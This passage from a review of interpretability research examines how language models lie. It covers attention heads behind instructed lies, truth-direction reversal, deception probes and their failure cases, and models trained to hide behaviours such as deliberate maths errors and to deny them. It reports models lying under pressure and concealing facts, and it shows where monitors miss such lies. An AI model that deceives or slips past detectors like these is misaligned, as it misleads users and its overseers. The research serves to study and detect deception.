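Long and colleagues also measured how well seven models followed the deceptive prompt. On plain statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful prompt to 10%, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell only from 99% to 60%. Campbell and colleagues had found the opposite in Llama 2, where the largest model lied best. Long and colleagues describe all the models as readily following deceptive instructions, but this overstates their results. Only the two models they went on to examine fell far below 50% on plain statements, and Mistral-7B still got 92% right. They used one deceptive prompt and no prefix. Changing the prompt or the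 prefix had greatly changed the Llama 2 results, so wording may explain the difference between the two Llama 3.1 models just as well as size does.

### Do a few heads control the lie?

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to lie when answering questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They used questions that the model almost always answered wrongly when told to lie and rarely got wrong otherwise. They then silenced attention heads by setting their outputs to zero, adding at each step the head that most reduced lying when silenced along with those already chosen. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate at which the model ordinarily made mistakes.

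This is stronger evidence than the 83% from Llama 2 for two reasons. First, copying activations from an honest run may also copy the right answer, whereas zeroing a head adds no information, so "Canberra" must come from elsewhere in the model. Second, random damage can't explain the result, because a scrambled model has almost no chance of naming the right capital. However, Huan and colleagues don't report a comparison with zeroing 12 randomly chosen heads. They did test heads in layers 13 and 15 by zeroing them one at a time, and most had little effect.

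For longer answers, they give an example with 20 heads silenced. When told to make something up about Jeff Bezos, the unaltered model described him as a line cook from New Orleans. With the heads silenced, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

Huan and colleagues also traced where in the text the model prepares its lie. Chat models wrap messages in a fixed template, which puts a few tokens without content between the question and the answer. The team examined these tokens with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer. In a question about the capital of Australia, the late layers favoured "Canberra" at the question mark. At one of the template tokens they shifted among "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model finally answered "Melbourne".

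Huan and colleagues blocked the flow of information in the model. Their results suggested that the subject of the question reaches the template tokens at around layer 10, the order to lie reaches them at around layers 11 and 12, and the result reaches the last token at around layer 13. Interfering with the template tokens disrupted lies but had little effect on honest answers. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying, but they compared lying only with plain truthful answering. The model might use the tokens in the same way for any instruction that adds a step, such as naming a different city in the same country.

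The scratchpad could also help explain why patching only the last position had so little effect in Llama 2. Accuracy doubled when Campbell and colleagues extended the patch from the last ten positions to the last fifteen. Their prefix takes up roughly a dozen tokens, so the template marker before it would fall at about the positions they added. Nobody has tested whether patching the marker caused the increase.

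Yang and colleagues ran the random-head control that the Llama 2 study lacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in an honest run with the heads' average outputs from lying runs. An average over many statements contains almost no information about the statement being tested, so if the patch moves the model towards a lie, the patched outputs must carry information about the instruction, not a ready-made wrong answer. Most heads had little or no effect. A handful, concentrated in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the change, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

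The patch also rotated the truth direction, and as Yang and colleagues added heads to the patch, the rotation and the effect on the answer grew together. They infer only that the two have a common cause, because the same heads drive both, and don't conclude that rotation causes lying.

### Are these heads specific to lying?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the heads involved in instructed lying with those involved in sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each task, Pandey ranked heads by how much their average output changes between two kinds of prompt:

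importance = ‖W (v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

Here v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are a head's average outputs under the two kinds of prompt, and W is the matrix that maps the head's output to the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 5,120 heads, 26 of the top 72 heads for instructed lying were also among the top 72 for sycophancy, compared with about one expected by chance. Across seven models, the shared portion ranged from 25% in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B.

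Even unrelated tasks normally share some heads. Pandey's comparisons with sentiment and topic found 4 to 7 times as many shared heads as expected by chance. The overlap for instructed lying is clearly above that range in five models, but not in the two Gemma models, where it is 5.5 and 7.0 times chance.

Pandey also tested whether the heads shared between sycophancy and judging statements false cause these behaviours. At 70 billion parameters, patching these heads was enough to restore the original behaviour, while patching random heads or heads with equally large output weights had almost no effect. Removing the shared heads did not show that the model needs them, which Pandey attributes to backup routes in large models. Campbell and colleagues' reverse patching under prompt 5 had suggested the same. The shared heads also affected instructed lying much less than sycophancy. In Llama-3.3-70B,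 their direct effect on the answer was about 6 times that of other heads for instructed lying and more than 2,000 times for sycophancy.

When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed. Huan and colleagues saw the reverse, with the model becoming more truthful when they silenced heads. Pandey's heads seem to carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which the model needs to contradict a user, whereas Huan and colleagues selected heads that help produce the lie. "Lying heads" can therefore mean different things depending on how researchers select them.

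### Do the layers match?

The table compares where each team located the change. The third column divides layer numbers by the total number of layers.

| Study and model | Layers | Share of depth | Heads | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 19–23 of 80 | 24–29% | 46 of 5,120 | No random heads |
| *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, Llama-2-7b-chat | About 13–19 of 32 | 41–59% | A sparse set | Steering at other stages |
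| Long and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 10–16 of 32 | 31–50% | Not tested | Neutral prompt |
| Huan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 10–15 of 32 | 31–47% | 12 of 1,024 | Honest answers |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 13–23 of 28 | 46–82% | A few per layer | None with random heads |
| Pandey, Llama-3.3-70B | Heads from all 80 | – | 26 of top 72 shared with sycophancy | Random and weight-matched heads |
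| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 13–15 of 32 | 41–47% | A handful | Random heads, spatial task |

The three studies of Llama-3.1-8B all point to layers between 10 and 16, although one compared features, one silenced components and one patched in averages. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, gives similar results. Huan and colleagues steered layers 10 to 15 and raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model was told to lie. Yang and Buzsáki could reduce lying effectively only by steering layers in the third stage, where the vectors turn. In every model they tested, the most important heads were also in that stage.

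LLaMA-2-70b-chat falls outside this band because its critical layers come earlier relative to its depth. Even within the Llama 2 family, the 7B model's critical layers come proportionally much later. A deep network may need a smaller share of its layers to recognise an easy fact, which would let the instruction take effect sooner, but none of these studies tests that explanation. Researchers can't find the relevant heads in a new model just by converting layers 19 to 23 of 80 into a percentage.

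Later papers cite the Llama 2 study mostly in passing. Huan and colleagues mention its 46 heads as an example of causal work on explicitly prompted lies. Pandey cites the five layers and 46 heads as evidence that lying concentrates in few heads. An early account of Yang and Buzsáki's project mentions the study only as an example of work with linear probes. Long and colleagues don't cite it. Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper has the best evidence that the reversal occurs in other models, but it doesn't cite the study either, so a search of the study's citations would miss that paper.

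## What does the signal measure, and does it carry over to lies nobody asked for?

When a model answers honestly, the truth of a statement always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on honest answers could be detecting either one. Campbell and colleagues acknowledged this ambiguity in their own signal. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the truth and the answer the model is supposed to give can differ.

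### Truth or the expected answer?

The system prompt in the game contains a secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe can't find the value just by detecting which letter comes next.

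Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing well until it lied to the rival in every test. At the last layer, a probe for the true value trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true value.

With a rival, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth. For any ally-trained probe, the scores on rival conversations therefore obey

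AUROC(truth) + AUROC(expected answer) = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 for truth scores 0.994 for the expected answer. The second score is simply one minus the first, so it doesn't show which of the two a particular probe tracks. Two other models never learned to lie properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was. Their ally-trained probes still mostly tracked the truth, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969.

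Bürger and colleagues had separated truth from negation in much the same way, by training on cases where the two don't match. The method needs labelled lies, which nobody has for a model whose lies have so far gone unnoticed. Jayabahu's second probe also had about twice as many training examples as the first, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the mixture.

Training a new probe for every prompt causes another problem. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, wording the instruction in 15 ways. New probes trained for each of 14 wordings scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, as if some wordings reversed the truth signal and others left it alone. A single probe, trained on the fifteenth wording and then kept fixed, scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, but both were perfect on ally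 conversations, so checking them on honest answers would not have revealed the difference.

The game is very simple, with one-letter answers and a secret stated outright in the prompt, so the perfect score of 1.000 may partly come from reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the secret by comparing two queue lengths. In a Gemma model told to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which a simple copy can't explain. But in this version, reward training never produced a model that lied selectively.

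A model also need not use a signal that a probe can read. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the Gemma model that Jayabahu only instructed to deceive, the ally-trained direction had more influence than the mixed one, even though the mixed probe was better at reading the truth. When the secret was 1, the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%.

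### What the argument implies for Llama 2

Jayabahu didn't test LLaMA-2-70b-chat, so applying the argument to it is an inference. A small model of the activations shows what would follow. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 under an honest prompt and −1 under a lying one. The expected answer is then s·t. Suppose a layer carries the truth along a direction u and the expected answer along a perpendicular direction v, with strengths a and b:

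x = a·t·u + b·s·t·v

Under honest prompts, true and false statements separate along a·u + b·v. Under lying prompts they separate along a·u − b·v. If u and v have length 1, the cosine similarity between these two truth directions is

c = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If the answer signal is three times as strong as the truth signal, c is (1 − 9) / (1 + 9), or −0.8. The two directions then point almost opposite ways, even though the truth signal is intact and the model has negated nothing. An answer signal that grows stronger in the later layers would therefore be enough to explain the late reversal in Llama 2, without the negation that Campbell and colleagues suggested.

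An answer signal can't explain why the probes agree in the earlier layers, because it would reverse there too. Something in those layers must stay the same when the instruction changes, either truth or a cruder property such as the familiarity of a combination of words. The early agreement is therefore the more informative half of the result. Jayabahu's game shows a similar pattern. In the models whose ally-trained probes ended up reversed, the same type of probe had identified the truth perfectly at earlier layers.

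Campbell and colleagues trained separate probes on honest and lying runs. Training a single probe on both would test whether Llama 2's later layers still represent the truth. If those layers held only the instruction and the expected answer, no linear probe could succeed on both kinds of run, because the truth depends on the combination of the two.

### Probes that look for deception

Researchers who want to catch deception have often trained probes on a different label, which is whether the prompt told the model to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model's reply is the same factual sentence under two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish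 the prompts using the activations during the reply. The last five tokens are excluded so that the probe can't rely on whether the sentence turns out to be true.

This probe was trained on simple facts, but it carried over to situations such as concealing insider trading, and Jayabahu gives its AUROC on such tests as 0.96 to 0.999. However, it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and according to Natarajan and colleagues, later work found that probes of this kind also flag fiction and role-play.

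Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reran the method at the UK AI Security Institute and found an error in how the released code sets the alarm threshold. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold corrected, the figure for the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the scores of 0.96 to 0.999 don't change.

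Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompt pair, the training facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and none of the other three explained more than 3%. In Llama-3.3-70B the prompt pair explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probe learns a particular kind of deceptive intent from the prompts. With the standard prompts, the average AUROC across ten test sets was 0.689, and the best single replacement pair raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each test set gave 0.797, but this required the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit that a real monitor might not reach.

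### Pressure instead of orders

Several of those ten test sets come from MASK, the benchmark Ren and colleagues built to measure lying under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples has a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a situation where a false answer would serve some goal. Ren and colleagues compare the model's answer in that situation with its answers to at least three neutral questions about the same fact. An evasive reply doesn't count as a lie, nor does an answer from a model with no consistent belief about the fact.

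In early 2025, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The lying was still partly instructed, because some scenarios had the model generate disinformation for someone else to use. Ren and colleagues also wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check whether the models had it.

The standard deception probe can fail when a model is pressured to lie rather than ordered to. On MASK's known facts, Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.374 for this probe, which is worse than chance. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score to 0.697. The standard probe did better on other tests, scoring 0.842 on MASK's disinformation examples and 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly asks for a lie.

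*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers a wider range of lies, some prompted and some trained into the model. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were close to chance in many of its settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained probes on other examples of deception and tested them on four of the *Liars' Bench* sets. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic probe about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for a probe that was trained on half of each test set and reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception.

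| Test set | The lie | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims a false identity, as instructed | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure report | Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain information about each kind of lie. The other probes do well only on the instructed lie, and on the harm-pressure sets they tend to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. The original benchmark results showed the same for Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.12 on the last set. Moustafa and colleagues infer that models represent a denial made for safety in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. Jayabahu's argument suggests another explanation,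 which is that safety training rewards a model for withholding dangerous knowledge, so a probe that tracks whether the model is doing what it should would rate the denial as honest. Neither study tests this. Some labels are also doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the harm-pressure choice set for Llama-3.3-70B, it disagreed with 34% of the benchmark's lie labels.

Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to have hidden behaviours, such as making deliberate mistakes in mathematics, and to deny them when asked. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it was lying. The type of probe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning isn't the only cause, because the probe was also at chance when the model was prompted, not trained,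 to hide what it knew about the user's gender.

More varied training data helps. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They tested one of the probes, which reads many layers and tokens, on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For five of the eight, it distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The weakest result was 0.63, for a model that underperforms in mathematics, and Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal it denies. However, asking the model whether it had lied, and comparing how likely it was to admit or deny it, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

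The same group also tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions. The models' false answers to these questions come from training, since the prompt doesn't tell them to lie. The probes detected these answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The test used only answers that another model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so it left out ambiguous cases.

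### Deception or obedience?

In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover objects to this whole line of work and names the Llama 2 study. If researchers compare a model told to lie with one told to be honest, the difference they find may reflect obedience to the word "lie" rather than deception. A detector built on that difference might then miss a model that chooses to deceive.

The objection applies more to the patching in the Llama 2 study than to its probes. Campbell and colleagues trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones under the same type of instruction, so a signal that only recorded the instruction to lie couldn't have helped. In the patching experiment, the instruction was the only difference between the two runs, so patching heads that only passed on the instruction would also restore honest answers. Yang and colleagues found a reversal in a spatial task that involves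 no lying, so the reversal itself isn't evidence of deception either.

Obedience does mislead other probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes in three situations where truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Another test makes false answers more likely than true ones, and a third gives the model a character with false beliefs. Every probe failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on data that included answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three tests, so the problem comes at least partly from the training examples researchers use.

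Glover's alternative is to study deception without telling models to lie. CapSen AI, the company Glover founded, put four models in 48 scenarios where honesty has a downside, such as acting as a sales assistant for a defective product. The models often lied. A direction computed from the difference between their deceptive and honest replies detected the deception with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 when replies were compared only within the same scenario. The direction mostly tracks concealment, because the models hid facts more often than they invented them.

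CapSen AI then added an explicit order to hide the problem and steered the models against the deception direction. The share of honest replies rose from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%. These are the company's own results, and the replies counted as honest weren't always accurate. One steered model said a battery "degrades completely", although in the scenario it loses only about 40% of its capacity in six months, and the grader still gave that reply a deception score of zero. The steering result also weakens Glover's objection somewhat, because if a direction from self-chosen deception can override an order to deceive, the two kinds of deception must have something in common.

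Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, got the opposite result with a direction computed from instructed lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction was easy to read, but adding it to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lying runs restored the truth in none of eight. A looser criterion had at first suggested eight successes out of eight, but Nyoma then checked the outputs and found answers such as "Snowfall" for Everest. Besides the source of the direction, the two experiments differed in model size and task. Glover's models had 4 to 70 billion parameters and only had to reveal a fact already in the conversation, while Nyoma's small model had to recall one. Steering can also work on instructed lying, as Huan and colleagues had already used it to make the larger Llama-3.1-8B more honest.

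### How much carries over?

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of instructed and uninstructed deception. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact in the system prompt and had a user ask about it. In one set of prompts, Luikham also instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. In the other, the model had only an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it had done so.

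A probe trained on instructed deception detected uninstructed deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed deception. The probe trained on uninstructed deception detected the instructed kind with an AUROC of 0.999. This second result is the better reply to Glover, because a probe trained without orders to lie can't have learned to detect obedience to them. Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a different kind of classifier. Its accuracy was 0.68 when trained on explicit lying and tested on implicit lying, and 0.76 in reverse.

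Steering carried over too. In cases where the model had made something up without being told to, Luikham subtracted a direction computed from instructed fabrication, and about 97% of the replies became honest. A direction from uninstructed fabrication made 86% honest, and random directions averaged 35%. The number of cases was small, but the gap between the real and random directions is large. The deception directions for the two settings partly overlap, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 expected by chance.

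The broad distinction between honest and deceptive replies carries over to uninstructed lies, but the finer one between fabrication and omission carries over less well. When Luikham trained probes on instructed replies to separate fabrication, omission and honesty, the probes recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. Without instructions, the model deceived mostly by omission, and its replies averaged 50 for omission and 6 for fabrication on a scale from 0 to 100. MASK excludes omissions by design, and the true-false questions in the Llama 2 study don't allow them.
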